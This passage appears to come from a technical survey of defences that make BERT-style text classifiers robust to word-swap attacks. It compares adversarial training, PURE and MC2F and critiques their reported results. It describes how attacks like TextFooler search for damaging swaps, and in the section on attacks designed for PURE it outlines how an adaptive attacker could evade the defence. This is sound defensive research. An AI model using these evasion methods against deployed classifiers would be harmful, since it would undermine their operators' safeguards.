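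It takes less computation to generate altered texts once, before the final round of training, and add them to the training data. These texts target an earlier version of the model and cover only a few of the possible swaps, but the method can still help considerably. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Searching for an Effective Defender* on a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.1% to 38.6%, while clean accuracy hardly changed, from 94.5% to 94.4%. PGD on embeddings gave 24.8% under attack and 94.7% on clean articles. Adding more altered texts may bring diminishing returns, as Wang and colleagues found on another dataset.

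### What happens to clean accuracy

Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB to improve clean accuracy and said they were setting aside the security benefits of adversarial training. In image recognition, adversarial training was known to lower clean accuracy, by as much as 15% on ImageNet. Earlier work on language had found that it raised clean accuracy, and their results agreed. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a later and larger model, from 88.5 to 88.8.

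The RoBERTa-large figure comes from combining seven FreeLB models for each task, so comparisons between single models are more informative. On CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, the median score over five runs rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with 67,000 training examples, accuracy rose only from 96.6% to 96.8%. The larger gain on the smaller dataset would fit the pattern Tsipras and colleagues found with handwritten digits, although a score of 96.6% also leaves little room for improvement. However, BERT-base's accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 84.8% to 83.5%.

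They also tested robustness by shifting the embeddings rather than altering the text. They used a 2,000-step search to see how far the loss could rise near each text, and the median rise was smaller with FreeLB than with PGD or ordinary training on all three tasks they examined. This test cannot show how the model would respond to an actual word swap.

Altinisik and colleagues compared the two approaches under attacks on text. They fine-tuned BERT on long reviews from IMDB and on a set of short reviews, using ordinary training and seven other methods. Three of these generated altered texts during training, using A2T, a version of A2T with a masked language model, or BERT-Attack. Two others, PGD and LDS, perturbed embeddings. LDS penalised differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, as TRADES does. The remaining two added new versions of the training texts that were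 not designed to fool the model. One of these was back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back.

They then ran four word-substitution attacks on each model. The table gives most of their results, with success rates averaged over the attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, long reviews | Clean accuracy, short reviews | Attack success, long reviews | Attack success, short reviews |
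|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 85.3% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Back-translation | 93.4% | 85.0% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Text altered by A2T | 92.6% | 83.6% | 59.5% | 56.1% |
| Text altered by A2T with a masked model | 92.7% | 83.9% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| Text altered by BERT-Attack | 92.6% | 84.6% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.8% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| LDS on embeddings | 93.2% | 86.5% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

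PGD on embeddings gave the best clean accuracy on both datasets but made the model slightly easier to attack on long reviews. Training on altered text lowered the success rate of attacks but reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points. The loss was greater on unfamiliar text. Models trained on short film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews of businesses reached 87.1% accuracy after ordinary training and 88.2% after PGD, but between 80.4% and 83.6% after training on altered text. A clean test set from the same source as the training data can therefore miss much of the accuracy loss a defence causes.

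Altinisik and colleagues' results for back-translation weaken their conclusion that text classifiers must be trained on altered text to be robust. Back-translation does not search for the model's mistakes. On long reviews, it gave the lowest average attack success rate of any method they tested, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and it took 211 minutes rather than about 1,500. On short reviews, it was about as effective as training on altered text.

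### Why the trade-off differs from that in images

In adversarial training on images, engineers shift pixel values slightly, as attackers do, so the training prepares a network for the attack. It can also lower clean accuracy, because it stops the network from relying on non-robust features.

The changes used to train a text classifier may be quite unlike those an attacker makes. Training with small shifts in the embeddings, which seldom alter the correct label, discourages overfitting and can improve accuracy on new texts. But an attacker cannot make such shifts and has to swap whole words, which may move an embedding much further than ε. A model can therefore gain clean accuracy from this training without becoming much harder to fool.

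Training on text with swapped words prepares a model for attacks that swap words, but some swaps change the text's meaning. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that this explains the loss of accuracy, because the altered text keeps its original label even when that label is no longer right. In support of this, surveys of human readers found that a sizeable minority of texts altered by BERT-Attack no longer fit their original label. If the loss comes partly from these mislabelled examples, substitutes that preserve the meaning should reduce it.

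They also offer evidence that PGD improves accuracy by teaching a model more about language. They fine-tuned models to label parts of speech and checked whether the units most associated with each part of speech responded to the right words. The share of matching words rose from 13% with ordinary training to 60% with PGD for adjectives, but fell from 100% to 0% for past-tense verbs. When they predicted parts of speech from the ten highest-ranked units alone, they scored 35.3% with PGD and 34.2% without it. These results are too mixed to establish that PGD improves accuracy in this way.

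### How much robustness embedding perturbations give

The weak robustness of PGD in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments may be due to their limit of 0.003 on perturbation size. FreeLB's original limits ranged from 0.15 to 0.6, according to *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026). If both measured size in the same way, FreeLB allowed perturbations at least fifty times as large. A perturbation of 0.003 might be large enough to regularise a model but far too small to resemble a word swap.

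Li and colleagues found that the size of the perturbation matters a great deal. Their method, FreeLB++, takes more steps than the original FreeLB and allows larger perturbations. On news articles, it raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 13.6 points higher than that of the best previous defence. The original FreeLB had therefore not reached the point where more robustness must reduce clean accuracy.

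The choice of attack also affects the result. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiments on long reviews, PGD training reduced A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% but increased TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T picks the word whose embedding has the largest loss gradient. PGD training tends to shrink these gradients, which may cause A2T to miss damaging swaps. TextFooler uses the model's confidence scores instead. Some of the apparent robustness against A2T could therefore come from a weaker search rather than from the model making fewer errors.

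Wang and colleagues tested all three embedding methods on six datasets. FreeLB raised both clean accuracy (by 0.06 to 1.86 points) and accuracy under TextFooler (by about 2 to 19 points) on every dataset. PGD lowered clean accuracy on all six, by less than one point each time, but was more robust than FreeLB on five. This small trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may arise because PGD updates the weights only on the final perturbation, while FreeLB also learns from weaker ones. TAVAT did better than PGD under TextFooler on three datasets and worse on the other three. None of the three methods made models robust in absolute terms. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was below 12% on four of the six datasets.

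*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for models that score texts, such as rerankers, which put search results in order, and the reward models used to train chat models. Adversarial training often improved both their robustness and their ordinary performance. But robustness to one kind of change was a poor guide to robustness to another. Stronger training against word swaps did not reliably protect these models against inserted content, and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it. On reward models, training against inserted content protected against word swaps better than PGD did.

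### Conflicting scores for FreeLB

Developers of defences that need less compute often use FreeLB as a baseline, but they disagree on how robust it is. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (Dang and Ma, 2025) presents MC2F, a defence that corrects suspicious embeddings. Like Wang and colleagues, Dang and Ma compare their defence with FreeLB on SST-2, using BERT-base and attacks from the TextAttack library.

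| Measure on SST-2 | Wang and colleagues | Dang and Ma |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.09% | 92.71% |
| Clean accuracy, FreeLB | 92.15% | 92.01% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, ordinary training | 6.32% | 6.10% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, FreeLB | 10.76% | 29.40% |
| Accuracy under TextBugger, ordinary training | 30.37% | 28.70% |
| Accuracy under TextBugger, FreeLB | 36.63% | 49.70% |

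FreeLB adds about 4 points of accuracy under TextFooler in one study and 23 in the other. The undefended models score almost the same in both studies, and TextFooler needs a similar average number of queries against them (87 and 91). If one team had used a much stronger version of the attack, these figures should also differ, because changes to an attack's limits usually affect undefended models. For example, Li and colleagues, who capped the share of words an attack could replace, measured 19.1% accuracy for ordinary BERT under TextFooler on news articles, while Dang and Ma measured 14.7%.

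Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues attacked the whole test set, while Dang and Ma do not state how many texts they used. Even if they attacked only 100, the standard error of a score of 29.4% would be about 4.6 points. The gap is more than 18 points.

The gap probably arose because the teams trained FreeLB differently. Wang and colleagues used the default settings from the original FreeLB paper, which were chosen to improve clean accuracy. Dang and Ma do not report theirs, so the published results are not enough to establish the cause. The results for FreeLB++ suggest that larger perturbations or more steps could produce such a gap. Differences between training runs may add to it, since Zhu and colleagues note that fine-tuning can be very unstable, and in two of their comparisons one adversarial run in five failed to converge.

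This uncertainty affects claims about defences that need less compute. A defence with 30% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 would look almost three times as robust as FreeLB when compared with one of these scores, but no better when compared with the other. To show that such a defence beats adversarial training, its developers need to tune the adversarial training for robustness and publish the settings.

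### Reducing the cost of adversarial training

Recent work has tried to reduce the computing resources that adversarial training needs. One approach is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. LoRA, for example, trains small matrices whose product is added to the existing weights, while BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output.

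Cohen and colleagues combine such methods with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings. A misspelling can split a word into different tokens and move it far outside the region allowed for these perturbations, so they also developed a variant that uses gradients to choose damaging misspellings. They report substantial gains on text with corrupted words or characters, especially when training data are scarce. Such text is a weaker test of robustness than an attack that searches for a model's errors.

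Training fewer weights saves memory, but the search for a perturbation still needs the same number of passes. Calculating how the loss changes with the embeddings requires backpropagation through the whole network, including the parts whose weights stay fixed. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) acknowledge that their method, which updates about 5% of the weights, similarly reduces memory use but not the number of calculations. Their experiments cover only image models.

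Running the search on a smaller model would reduce computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that does this for classifiers built on large language models. The method removes parts of the model to make a smaller copy, finds damaging perturbations of the copy's internal representations, and uses them to train a small add-on to the full model. If a pass through the copy took half as much computation as one through the full model, PGD with three steps would take as much as 2.5 pairs of passes through the full model, instead of 4.

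A perturbation that damages the copy may do little to the full model, which would then learn from weak examples. To account for this, the evaluation runs every attack against the full model with its add-on. The tasks are film-review classification, spam detection and an artificial task called PasswordMatch, and the main attacks append a string of tokens to the input. Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another, so results against appended strings would not show how well the method resists synonym swaps.

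## Removing the largest principal component: the PURE defence

Wang and colleagues designed PURE (short for "purified representation") to make text classifiers robust without searching for damaging changes, as adversarial training does. PURE alters how a classifier combines the embeddings of a text's tokens. On film-review sentences, it raised a BERT model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 6.32% to 30.37% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.09% to 90.88%.

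### How PURE processes a text

BERT's last layer produces an embedding for each token. A classifier has to combine these into one embedding for the whole text before it can choose a label. PURE does this in five steps:

1. Arrange the embeddings in a matrix X, with one row for each token.
2. Find the top principal component, v₁, the direction along which the rows of X are largest overall. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of splitting a matrix into parts ordered by size, gives this direction as a vector of length 1.
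3. Subtract from each embedding the part that lies along v₁, which replaces X with X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.
4. Apply self-attention, in which each token's embedding takes in information from the others.
5. Average the resulting embeddings and pass the average to the layer that chooses the label.

Suppose a text has three tokens with the two-dimensional embeddings (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their squared components add up to 27 along the first axis and 2 along the second. No other direction gives a total above 27, so v₁ is (1, 0). Each token has a component of 3 in that direction, so PURE subtracts (3, 0) from each. This removes the large component the tokens share and keeps the differences between them, leaving (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

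Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average from every vector, but the procedure Wang and colleagues describe does not. In the example, after subtracting the average, the tokens would differ only along the second axis, so the top component would be (0, 1), and removing it would erase the differences between them. Without the subtraction, the top component tends to follow what a text's tokens have in common, provided the common part is large.

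The example also suggests why the model needs fine-tuning with PURE in place. The subtraction changes the average of the three embeddings from (3, 0) to (0, 0). In a real text, v₁ rarely matches the direction of the average exactly, so some of the average remains, but PURE may remove most of it. During fine-tuning, BERT can learn to put label information in other directions.

The self-attention in step 4 comes from *Simple Parameter-free Self-attention Approximation* (Zhai, Hao and colleagues, 2023). Ordinary self-attention uses trained weights and compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The version in PURE has no trained weights, and its computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. The engineer must choose its scaling factor, α.

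To save time, PURE normally uses a randomised SVD. It multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors to get a smaller matrix that covers nearly the same directions, and decomposes that instead. Wang and colleagues use eight random vectors by default; more would make the approximation closer. If the program draws new random vectors for each prediction, the model can give slightly different confidence scores for the same text.

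### The isotropy hypothesis

Wang and colleagues expect PURE to work by making embeddings more isotropic, meaning that no direction dominates. They cite earlier work showing that very common words tend to line up with the top principal component. They argue that this component therefore carries little information about a text's label but gives an attacker a predictable direction in which to push embeddings. Suppose the squared lengths of a text's embeddings along five directions are 100, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Removing the first leaves four directions of equal weight. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this more even spread leaves fewer weak spots in the boundary between labels. They also expect a small loss of clean accuracy, because the top component contains some useful information.

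In the three-token example, an attack that moves every token by (1, 0) has no effect, because PURE then subtracts (4, 0) instead of (3, 0). But if an attack moves the last token from (3, −1) to (3, 0), most of the change remains. PURE can therefore help only to the extent that an attacker's word swaps move embeddings along the direction PURE removes, or that fine-tuning makes the model less sensitive in the other directions.

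In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) found that less isotropy usually improves performance on clean text. They trained models with the loss

cross-entropy + λ · (1 − isotropy score)

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. The isotropy score is 1 when embeddings spread equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. A positive λ therefore rewards isotropy and a negative λ discourages it. They fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks, running each combination five times. With a negative λ, the average score was higher than with ordinary training in 21 of the 27 combinations, mostly by less than one point. Scores tended to fall when they increased isotropy.

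Rudman and Eickhoff offer an explanation based on mathematical work by Mickus and colleagues. A good classifier gathers the embeddings of each class into a cluster, and isotropy works against clustering. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, because a change that makes a model slightly less accurate on clean text could still make it harder to fool. If both groups are right, isotropy makes a model more robust but less accurate, and PURE loses some accuracy as a result.

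It is less clear that PURE increases isotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff define isotropy by how vectors spread around their average, so the position of the average makes no difference. In the three-token example, PURE moves the average from (3, 0) to (0, 0) but doesn't change the spread around it, so by this definition the embeddings are no more isotropic than before. The effect on real embeddings could differ, because PURE removes a different direction from each text.

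Wang and colleagues support their hypothesis with plots in which common words cluster around the dominant direction in ordinary models and scatter in a model with PURE. They also estimate the anisotropy of the embeddings, which is 0.129 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. With PURE, it is 0.002 for the embeddings entering the module and 0.008 for those leaving it. Most of the change therefore comes from how fine-tuning reshapes BERT's own layers, and the module itself slightly raises the estimate.

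They subtract this estimate from a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, so the estimate is presumably an average cosine similarity too. Rudman and Eickhoff show that such averages are unreliable because they fall to zero whenever the vectors' average is zero, however the vectors are spread. When they trained BERT with a penalty on cosine similarity, the vectors' average moved, but the isotropy score was only 0.004. The low estimates for PURE could likewise come from a shifted average. Rudman and Eickhoff's score would be a better test of PURE's embeddings, as long as it was computed on many more than 768 tokens, the number of dimensions in BERT's embeddings.

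### Accuracy on eight datasets

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with PURE and with several other defences, then attacked the models using the TextAttack library's default settings. SST-2 and MR consist of film-review sentences, and CR of customer reviews. In SUBJ, the model separates subjective from objective sentences. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SICK, whether one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, and the researchers did not test adversarial training on these two.

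In the table, the first number in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under TextFooler, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD | FreeLB | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.09 / 6.32 | 91.21 / 12.63 | 92.15 / 10.76 | 90.88 / 30.37 |
| SUBJ | 97.40 / 25.30 | 97.15 / 46.90 | 97.50 / 44.40 | 96.75 / 67.85 |
| CR | 92.28 / 3.99 | 91.76 / 14.63 | 92.82 / 11.70 | 88.82 / 37.23 |
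| MR | 85.64 / 5.35 | 85.18 / 11.35 | 86.30 / 7.32 | 85.64 / 25.89 |
| MRPC | 84.40 / 2.32 | 84.06 / 9.86 | 85.45 / 11.48 | 82.20 / 17.22 |
| SICK | 86.93 / 20.81 | 86.24 / 37.18 | 88.79 / 28.05 | 84.32 / 38.67 |
| SIQA | 61.51 / 3.68 | – | – | 59.57 / 11.62 |
| CSQA | 57.17 / 3.28 | – | – | 55.96 / 7.61 |

PURE lowered clean accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, by 0.65 to 3.46 points, and left it unchanged on MR. It raised accuracy under TextFooler on all eight, by 4 to 43 points. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences, the model with PURE classified 22 fewer sentences correctly without an attack and 438 more under TextFooler. This trade-off is worthwhile if attacks are common, but TextFooler still made the model misclassify two-thirds of the sentences it had classified correctly.

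The largest loss of clean accuracy, 3.46 points on CR, is also one of the least certain, because CR has only 376 test reviews and the loss is a difference of 13 reviews. The loss of 2.61 points on SICK is stronger evidence. SICK has 4,906 test pairs, so a loss that large would rarely result from the choice of pairs alone.

PURE was more robust to TextFooler than PGD and FreeLB on all six datasets where Wang and colleagues compared them, but its lead varied widely. On CR, it was 22.6 points ahead of PGD. On SICK, it was only 1.5 points ahead of PGD, its clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower, and it did slightly worse under PWWS. FreeLB had higher clean accuracy than PURE on every dataset, by 0.7 to 4.5 points. An engineer who can run FreeLB and cares mostly about clean text therefore has little reason to choose PURE.

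These comparisons probably overstate PURE's advantage, because Wang and colleagues used default settings for the other defences. Dang and Ma report a much higher score for FreeLB on SST-2. Compared with their results, PURE is only one point more robust and about one point less accurate on clean text. Much of PURE's lead of nearly 20 points in the table may therefore come from how Wang and colleagues trained FreeLB.

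PURE also helped against the other two attacks on SST-2, raising accuracy from 30.37% to 47.17% under TextBugger and from 13.78% to 36.02% under PWWS. Some of the gain under PWWS may come from the model ignoring real changes in meaning, which human readers found PWWS often makes. This is less likely for TextBugger, which relies partly on misspellings.

The models remained very fragile on the common-sense tests. On SIQA, the model with PURE answered 11.62% of questions correctly under the TextFooler attack, compared with 3.68% for the ordinary model. Random guessing would score about 33%, because each question has three possible answers.

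#### Training on altered text instead

Wang and colleagues also compared PURE with training on altered versions of the SST-2 sentences. They added one to four altered versions of each training sentence, which made the training data two to five times its original size. More altered sentences generally made the model more robust, but the gains levelled off at around four to five times the original data. No amount they tried made the model as robust as PURE did. With PURE, the three attacks had an average success rate of 58.35%.

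This version of SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, so four altered copies of each would total 27,680. At TextFooler's average of 87 queries per sentence, generating the copies would take about 2.4 million forward passes before training began.

#### Clean accuracy on unfamiliar text

A defence may lose more accuracy on text from a new source, as training on altered text did in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues tested PURE for this by training on one dataset and testing on another. When they trained on customer reviews and tested on film reviews from SST-2, clean accuracy was 84.24% with ordinary fine-tuning and 77.65% with PURE. When they swapped the datasets, it was 85.37% and 82.18%. These losses of 6.6 and 3.2 points are larger than the 1.2 points PURE lost when both training and testing used SST-2. PURE was still more robust than the ordinary model on the film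 reviews, with 21.53% accuracy under TextFooler compared with 3.95%.

PURE's results for transfer between MR and SST-2 look better. A PURE model trained on MR scored 95.72% on SST-2, compared with 93.68% for the ordinary model. However, both scores are higher than the 92.09% from ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 itself. SST-2's sentences come from the same collection as MR's, so a model trained on one may have seen some of the other's test sentences.

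### Training and prediction time

Wang and colleagues timed the defences on MRPC, which has the longest texts, using one graphics card. Besides adversarial training, they timed two methods that use synonyms. SAFER averages a model's predictions over randomly altered versions of a text, and DNE mixes each word's embedding with those of its synonyms. The last column shows how much each defence reduced the average success rate of the three attacks.

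| Method | Training time | Prediction time | Fall in average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| TAVAT | 1.6 | 1.0 | 10.43 points |
| FreeLB, 5 steps | 2.6 | 1.0 | 12.07 points |
| PGD, 5 steps | 3.3 | 1.0 | 10.82 points |
| SAFER | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.45 points |
| DNE | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.99 points |
| PURE, randomised SVD | 1.2 | 1.1 | 17.17 points |

The falls shown for SAFER and DNE follow from Wang and colleagues' main results, because the two figures appear to be swapped in their runtime table. SAFER hardly helped on MRPC, although the apparent swap makes it look almost as effective as PURE for less computation. DNE helped about as much as PURE on this measure, but took nearly three times as long to make predictions and reduced clean accuracy to 73.04%, compared with 82.20% for PURE.

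PURE adds some computation to every prediction, whereas adversarial training adds none. If ordinary fine-tuning takes 10 hours, PGD would take 33 and PURE 12, so PURE would save 21 hours of training. But it would add six minutes to every hour that the ordinary model would spend on predictions, which would cancel the saving after 210 such hours. Its saving over FreeLB would last 140 hours, and its saving over TAVAT only 40. For a classifier in constant use, PURE may therefore need more computation overall, although the extra work comes in small amounts and the engineer avoids a long training run.

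With an exact SVD, training took 1.9 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and prediction took 1.5 times as long. PURE's low running time therefore depends on the randomised SVD.

### Which steps make the model robust

If removing the top component explained PURE's robustness, removal alone should produce most of the gain. Wang and colleagues tested each step separately on SST-2:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under PWWS |
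|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% |
| Component removal alone | 91.71% | 10.27% | 35.15% | 16.75% |
| Self-attention alone | 91.98% | 16.09% | 40.20% | 21.75% |
| Both | 90.88% | 30.37% | 47.17% | 36.02% |

Removal alone raised accuracy under TextFooler by about 4 points, and self-attention alone raised it by about 10. Together they raised it by 24 points, well over the sum of the two. On MRPC, removal alone added 5.5 points, self-attention alone added 10, and both together added 14.9, slightly less than the sum.

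These results are evidence against isotropy as the main explanation, because the self-attention step does more by itself than removal does, and it doesn't remove a dominant direction. But removal may work properly only with the self-attention step. Removing the component can cancel most of a text's average embedding, as in the three-token example, so a model that averages what remains may have little information to use. Self-attention changes the embeddings before they are averaged, which could preserve more information. This would explain the large combined effect on SST-2, but not why there is no such effect on MRPC.

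Wang and colleagues write that each step is effective alone and significantly surpasses the other defences. However, removal alone does not surpass PGD, which reached 12.63% under TextFooler on SST-2. Self-attention alone surpasses both PGD and FreeLB there, and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.11 points. On MRPC, it reached 12.35% under TextFooler, about one point more than FreeLB, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.92 points. Self-attention alone therefore comes closer than the full defence to robustness without a loss of accuracy.

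The result for the full defence also depends heavily on the scaling factor α:

| α | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.43% | 17.46% |
| 1.0 | 91.32% | 23.28% |
| 1.5 | 90.88% | 30.37% |
| 2.0 | 90.50% | 20.48% |
| 2.5 | 90.39% | 18.67% |

Wang and colleagues set α to 1.5. The scores at that setting are identical to their main results for SST-2, so they appear to have compared the settings on the same test sentences. If so, the 30.37% figure is the best of several attempts and is probably higher than an engineer would get on new text. Even the worst setting was more robust than PGD and FreeLB with their default settings, so the choice of α cannot explain the whole advantage.

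#### The effect of the randomised decomposition

The randomised SVD was meant to save time, but it also made the models more robust. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.49% with an exact SVD and 30.37% with a randomised one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness may act as a regulariser during training, and that it may also make the model's outputs less predictable and so harder to attack effectively.

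Other experiments with PURE also suggest that randomness matters. Accuracy under TextFooler fell as the approximation became more accurate, from 30.37% with 8 random vectors to 27.84% with 16 and 25.70% with 32, which is close to the result for the exact SVD. If unpredictable outputs are the cause, about 6 points of PURE's 24-point gain on SST-2 may come from disrupting TextFooler's search rather than from removing the model's errors. Researchers could test this by training a model with the randomised SVD, then switching to the exact SVD before attacking it.

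The gap was much larger on MRPC, where accuracy under TextFooler was 3.86% with an exact SVD and 17.22% with a randomised one. But clean accuracy also differed, at 75.77% and 82.20%. The exact version may simply have trained badly, because the gradients of an SVD become unstable when two components are almost equally large. The published results also conflict, since these accuracies imply that the exact version reduced average attack success by about 2.8 points, while the runtime table lists 13.66.

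The same experiments leave some doubt about how much clean accuracy PURE loses on SST-2. With 16 random vectors, clean accuracy was 92.15%, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, and the model was nearly as robust as with 8. Wang and colleagues also report two clean accuracies for the default version, 90.88% in most of their results and 91.76% in the comparison with an exact SVD. Small changes in the settings or errors in the tables therefore produce differences of about one point, and the true loss on SST-2 could be close to zero. However, PURE also lost accuracy on most of the other datasets, so it probably loses some on average.

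### Results on other language models

Wang and colleagues tested PURE on 13 models using SST-2. For every model, clean accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 6 points and accuracy under TextFooler rose. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, for seven of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 92.09 / 6.32 | 90.88 / 30.37 |
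| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 95.17 / 10.43 | 94.67 / 16.80 |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 96.54 / 9.88 | 94.95 / 37.78 |
| GIST-base | 109 million | 92.86 / 5.82 | 89.02 / 24.22 |
| OPT-125m | 125 million | 92.48 / 4.56 | 86.44 / 13.67 |
| OPT-350m | 331 million | 93.25 / 4.72 | 90.28 / 16.31 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | 93.47 / 5.66 | 91.43 / 9.06 |

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once and learn by filling in masked words. GIST is built to produce text embeddings. PURE worked worst on OPT and Qwen2.5, which are decoders and learn by predicting the next token, as chat models do. OPT-125m lost 6.04 points of clean accuracy and gained 9.11 points under the TextFooler attack. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 2.04 points and gained only 3.40, with no improvement under PWWS and a slight decline under TextBugger.

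Wang and colleagues suggest that larger generative models spread the effects of an attack over several principal components, so removing one isn't enough. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because DeBERTa-large has nearly as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B and gained 27.9 points. The type of model is a more likely explanation. Timkey and van Schijndel had earlier found that one dimension dominates the similarity between sentences in encoders, while in GPT-2, a decoder, the top three contribute more equally.

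Removing more components from Qwen2.5-0.5B fits this explanation up to a point:

| Components removed | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 93.47% | 5.66% | 34.71% | 16.91% |
| 1 | 91.43% | 9.06% | 34.27% | 16.91% |
| 3 | 91.16% | 13.18% | 39.81% | 21.86% |
| 5 | 87.64% | 13.73% | 39.32% | 23.56% |

Removing three components instead of one clearly improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.27 points. Removing five lowered clean accuracy by another 3.5 points and added little robustness. Even the best of these results under TextFooler is less than half of what PURE achieved on BERT-base. On encoders, removing more than one component sharply reduced clean accuracy, so an engineer would have to find the right number for each type of model.

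The right number of components to remove may also depend on the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of legal texts, in which the top component might represent an important legal concept. Removing it would then reduce accuracy more than it did on film reviews. They propose that a future version could check what the component contains before removing it.

PURE's developers did not test it on any model with more than a billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, and they do not know whether the gains would carry over. Engineers usually fine-tune such models with LoRA, which would make the effect of PURE harder to isolate. The developers also did not test models that write text, and they warn that the removed components may contain details that a model needs for fluent and varied writing. Together with the weak results on Qwen2.5, these limits give little reason to expect PURE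 in its present form to protect chat models.

### Attacks designed for PURE

TextFooler predates PURE, but it responds to the defence to some extent because it queries the defended model. If PURE cancels the effect of a swap, the model's confidence hardly falls and TextFooler tries another. The robustness that Wang and colleagues measured therefore isn't entirely due to their using an attack that wasn't designed for PURE.

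An attacker who knew about PURE could do better. Wang and colleagues describe one who looks only for changes perpendicular to the components that PURE removes. In the three-token example, that means moving tokens along the second axis, where PURE leaves most of the change in place. A real attacker has to swap whole words, so they cannot choose a direction freely. But an attacker with access to the model's weights could calculate how far each candidate swap moves the embeddings outside the top component and try the most promising swaps first.

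The attacker could also get around the randomness by averaging the model's confidence scores over several identical queries, or by searching on a copy of the model that uses an exact SVD. Wang and colleagues think the randomness would make an adaptive attack significantly harder, but they did not try one, and they call such a test a critical next step. So far, the evidence for PURE's robustness comes from three attacks that predate the defence by at least five years, and the true robust accuracy could be much lower than 30%.

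### Transforming embeddings without further training

PURE requires training, so Wang and colleagues say it is unsuitable for anyone who can use a model only through a company's interface. Adding it to a classifier that has already been trained would probably do serious harm. In the three-token example, the layer that chooses the label would have learned from averages such as (3, 0) but would now receive (0, 0).

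The idea behind PURE comes from methods that need no further training. Mu and Viswanath's All-But-The-Top algorithm takes a finished set of word embeddings, subtracts their average and removes several of the top principal components. The resulting vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better than the originals. Other researchers applied versions of this to the last layer of models such as BERT. PURE differs by calculating the component separately for each text, during fine-tuning.

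These earlier results provide little evidence about robustness. Rudman and Eickhoff point out that studies of component removal have mostly tested word similarity, which only partly measures how useful the embeddings are. A transformation that brings synonyms closer together might make a classifier less sensitive to synonym swaps, but only if the classifier can still use the transformed embeddings.

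AdvFooler, by Hoang and colleagues, is the nearest alternative to PURE in Wang and colleagues' comparison that can work with an already trained model. It adds random noise to the model's internal representations at each layer when the model makes a prediction. On SST-2, it reached 90.55% clean accuracy and 11.56% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, both lower than PURE. Across the six datasets on which it was tested, AdvFooler reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 points and raised accuracy under TextFooler by 2.4 to 10.7 points. It added nothing to training time, but predictions took 1.5 times as long. Because the noise is designed to confuse an attack's search, the gains under TextFooler may overstate how many of the model's errors it removes.

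## Correcting embeddings with a learned model of clean text

PURE changes the embeddings of every text, including clean text, and usually loses some clean accuracy. Dang and Ma's defence, MC2F (Manifold-Correcting Causal Flow), corrects a text's embedding only if it looks abnormal. On three datasets, they report 52.6% to 54.0% accuracy under TextFooler, with clean accuracy equal to or slightly above that of ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that MC2F resolves the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

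### Where attacked texts land

BERT-base can represent a text as a vector of 768 numbers. The vectors of real texts are thought to lie on or near a manifold, a surface with fewer than 768 dimensions, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. If word swaps push a text's vector off this surface, a defender may be able to detect the shift and undo it.

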